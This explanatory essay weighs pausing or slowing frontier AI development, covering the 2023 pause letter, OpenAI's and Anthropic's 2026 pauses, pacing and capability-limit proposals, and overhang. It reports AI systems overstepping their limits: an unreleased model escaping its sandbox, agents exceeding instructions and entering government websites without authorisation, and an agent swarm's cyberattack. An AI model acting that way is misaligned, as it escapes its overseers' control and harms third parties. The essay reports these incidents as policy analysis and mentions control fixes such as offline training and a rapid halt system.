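Human reproductive cloning is the strongest example for people who want a long delay. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Britain banned the cloning of people in 2001, many other countries also banned it, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Researchers in China cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person may well be possible, but nobody has given credible evidence of doing it. The restraint has lasted almost 30 years partly because few people wanted the technology. It offered little profit and no military advantage, whereas superintelligence might offer a lot of both.

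### Letters asking for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading company announced a pause in response, and Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company that July.

Even if every company had agreed, the letter might have delayed AI by less than six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5.

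Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asks what people would have done with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are much more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to do alignment research late, but governments could have used six months in 2023 to write laws and train inspectors, which did not require a more capable model.

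The institute's October 2025 statement called for governments to ban superintelligence for no fixed length of time. The ban would last until there was both a broad scientific consensus that people could build superintelligence safely and strong public support. No government had imposed such a ban by December 2026.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a delay of any particular length. Their request was more modest than the one in 2023, but it came from people whose own work it might slow.

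### Companies that stopped for days or weeks

OpenAI paused some of its training three weeks later. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not quite meet the company's safety standard.

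OpenAI was able to make some specific changes in eleven days. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A short pause suits this kind of problem because engineers know what went wrong and can tell when they have fixed it, but they have no comparable test for whether they have aligned a superintelligence.

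Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident forced the decision. Pretraining should now begin in January 2027, unless Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its progress.

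The finished model may be less than six weeks late, since researchers can improve their methods and use the chips for other work in the meantime. Anthropic's staff changes may matter more. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following, including some of its most senior researchers.

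Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announces the delay and outlines a law to slow the whole industry. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work among their staff. They would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait on its own.

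The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model would make it 2 times as fast. Keeping the new model out of research for 90 days would set the company back by about two weeks. If the new model would make research 10 times as fast, the same wait would set the company back by about 75 days.

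The rule would therefore slow an intelligence explosion much more than it would slow steady progress. With a 90-day wait for each new generation, AI could help build at most about four generations a year. But somebody would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each just below the limit.

Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes Anthropic can persuade rivals to adopt safer practices by being both successful and careful, though he admits that a leading company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence while setting a safety standard that is still woefully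 inadequate.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed a different approach in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

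According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, OpenAI wants limits even if alignment succeeds, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested measuring such limits by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers often use pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

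This measure is attractive partly because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger computers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers it to a limit on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but had three objections to using pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could make their systems much more capable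 without breaking the limit.

Limits of this kind have no set length. They might hardly delay superintelligence if safety research went well, or hold it back for decades if the research stalled. In the second case, companies would have to keep their promise while a profitable model sat unused.

### Whose interests a slowdown serves

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself. Leading companies can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a smaller competitor, and they keep their lead if everyone has to slow down together.

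Some of Amodei's critics want stricter regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei asked for a slowdown. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would let companies take time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

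This is a good reason to let someone other than the companies write the rules, but not to think the danger is invented, since a company can profit from a necessary rule. Parts of the plan would also be inconvenient for Anthropic. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new law.

### How long one company could wait alone

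Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause:

- A leading company stops by itself and uses up some or all of its lead.
- A government imposes a moratorium, or forbids deployment until a system meets safety standards.
- Several governments agree on a prohibition and check that everyone obeys it.

He finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Ending at that point also keeps the pause short. When he wrote in early 2026, it was unclear which company was ahead, and any lead was a few months.

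The lead over models that anyone can download is about as short. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If every company with closed models stopped and the developers of downloadable models kept their pace, anyone could have an equally capable model by about March 2027. A company that stopped alone might lose its lead to another company with closed models even sooner.

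Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly half as long as that three-month gap. The 1.3-year pause just before launch that is often optimal in Bostrom's model is about five times as long as the gap.

Three months may be too low for some purposes. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, and companies have stronger models they have not released. But a pause becomes harder to extend as more developers reach the same level, because each would have to agree. Once someone has published a dangerous model for download, nobody can recall all the copies.

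### A ten-year delay

A delay of several years would therefore need governments to act. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario subtitled *Plan A*, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation that it considers plausible enough to aim for, whereas it had presented *AI 2027* as a prediction.

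In the scenario, the two governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production, but the economy keeps growing. The average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, which requires growth of roughly 70% a year for ten years. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, but if it were possible, people would give up much less by waiting than under a ban that froze AI at its present level.

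One reader objected that the scenario seems to assume American leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028 and connect it with their China policy. The reader thought a government that accepted this view might simply take over the AI companies. There may also be less time than the scenario allows, since by November the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

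Allowing some AI development to continue could make an agreement easier to enforce. A secret project with 100,000 processors would have little advantage over larger and more advanced approved projects. If governments had dismantled the chip industry instead, the same secret project might be the most powerful in the world.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Attempts so far to slow AI down provide some evidence about five of them.

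| What could go wrong | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warnings go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and people stop listening | Companies did not act on the 2023 letter, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown in 2026 |
| People pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again | OpenAI paused again about a month after announcing its first pause |
| The campaign provokes supporters of AI into resisting regulation | Sacks attacked Amodei's plan within days |
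| Work moves to less careful developers | OpenAI's pauses were too short for much work to move |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | OpenAI's September pause ended after 11 days |

The table is mildly encouraging about short pauses by companies, but it contains almost no evidence about the dangers of government action. A moratorium with an exemption for national security could push AI into military projects, where fewer people would know what was happening. An international ban could lead to cheating, or to a war over accusations of cheating. The authorities needed to enforce it might become oppressive. Bostrom also fears that a pause could cause a recession, and that people who expected a poorer future would fight harder over what they had.

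A longer pause that covers more countries would give researchers more time, but it would also increase these dangers. Bostrom suggests that a limited agreement could reduce them. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as they approached dangerous systems, both governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

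A campaign can also do good without achieving a pause. Bostrom mentions that companies or governments might spend more on safety as an acceptable alternative to pausing.

### Overhang

A long pause could also create an overhang, with AI capabilities jumping suddenly when the pause ends. People would then face that jump without having learned anything from intermediate systems.

The overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given task every year, a fixed budget would cover about 1.6 times as much work after a six-month pause and about 16,000 times as much after a ten-year pause. Bostrom's extreme case is a pause that lasts until people can run superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, when no government could control it.

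These figures assume that everything except the forbidden training continues as before. But chipmakers would sell fewer AI chips if their biggest customers could not use them. If a pause also drove away investment, as wolajacy fears, the overhang would be smaller. Governments could also restrict chips and research directly, as the treaty proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares would, or end the pause gradually by raising the permitted size of training runs each year. The gradual approach would work only if governments could still enforce the limits once computing had become thousands of times cheaper.

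Some people have used overhang as an argument for hurrying. If developers always run the most capable AI they can, it will occupy most of the world's suitable computers, and nobody will suddenly be able to run thousands of copies at high speed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* that hurrying would not prevent a sudden jump:

- Intelligence may have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence took many generations, but it was still too quick for other animals to adapt.
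- An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there is plenty of room for improvement.
- Training may need far more computing power than running the finished system. As soon as training ended, its makers could use the same chips to run many fast copies.

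The point about training is especially strong because it doesn't depend on a new discovery. If a company trained a system on 100,000 chips and each copy needed ten to run, it could run 10,000 copies on the day training finished. A steady pace of development would not remove this overhang.

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that building more AI systems as early as possible would help people learn to align them. Amodei would disagree, because he regards current models as an almost endless source of insight, but people could still study existing models during a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then later rushed to build far more computing hardware. That is a reason to distrust his use of the argument, but it doesn't show the argument is wrong.

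Their reply is a convincing argument against racing, but it leaves open whether a long pause would make the eventual jump larger. They have less reason than most people to worry about this, because they would lift their ban only after researchers had solved alignment, when a sudden jump should be much less dangerous. Overhang is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a pause to end on a fixed date.

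Nuclear weapons designers kept working during the testing moratorium, and when the Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn of 1961, it exploded dozens of bombs. No pause in AI has lasted long enough to show whether a similar burst would follow.

### Weeks compared with centuries

The table compares delays that companies have tried with longer ones that people have proposed. The third column gives the number of deaths worldwide during each delay at the 2025 rate, which is the most that an earlier and successful superintelligence could have prevented. The last column shows how much METR's task horizon would grow over that time if it doubled every 3.6 months.

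| Delay | Length | Deaths in that time | Growth in task horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 1.9 million | 7% |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research | 14 days | 2.4 million | 9% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 6 weeks | 7 million | 30% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 10 to 16 million | 46% to 77% |
| The 2023 letter | 6 months | 32 million | About threefold |
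| Plan A | 10 years | 630 million | Too large to estimate usefully |

The company delays probably caused far fewer deaths than the table allows for, and gained less time, because the rest of the industry carried on. Ten years is about 87 times as long as the six weeks Anthropic has accepted, and the 200 years of Goertzel's AI nanny would be more than 1,700 times as long.

OpenAI resumed training because it was satisfied with its new safeguards, and nobody knows how long it would have waited otherwise, so this doesn't show that six weeks is the longest anyone could manage. These pauses also provide little evidence that a century-long delay is possible, because the companies chose when to stop and restart, no rival had to join them, and no inspector had to find a hidden data centre.

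The pauses show that companies' behaviour can change quickly. In 2023 no leading company stopped in response to the letter calling for a six-month pause, but in the second half of 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic postponed a new model. OpenAI acted after its systems had broken out of their limits, and Amodei cited a cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents as one reason he wanted a slowdown. A more serious incident might persuade governments to impose a much longer delay, provided people could still stop the system that caused it.
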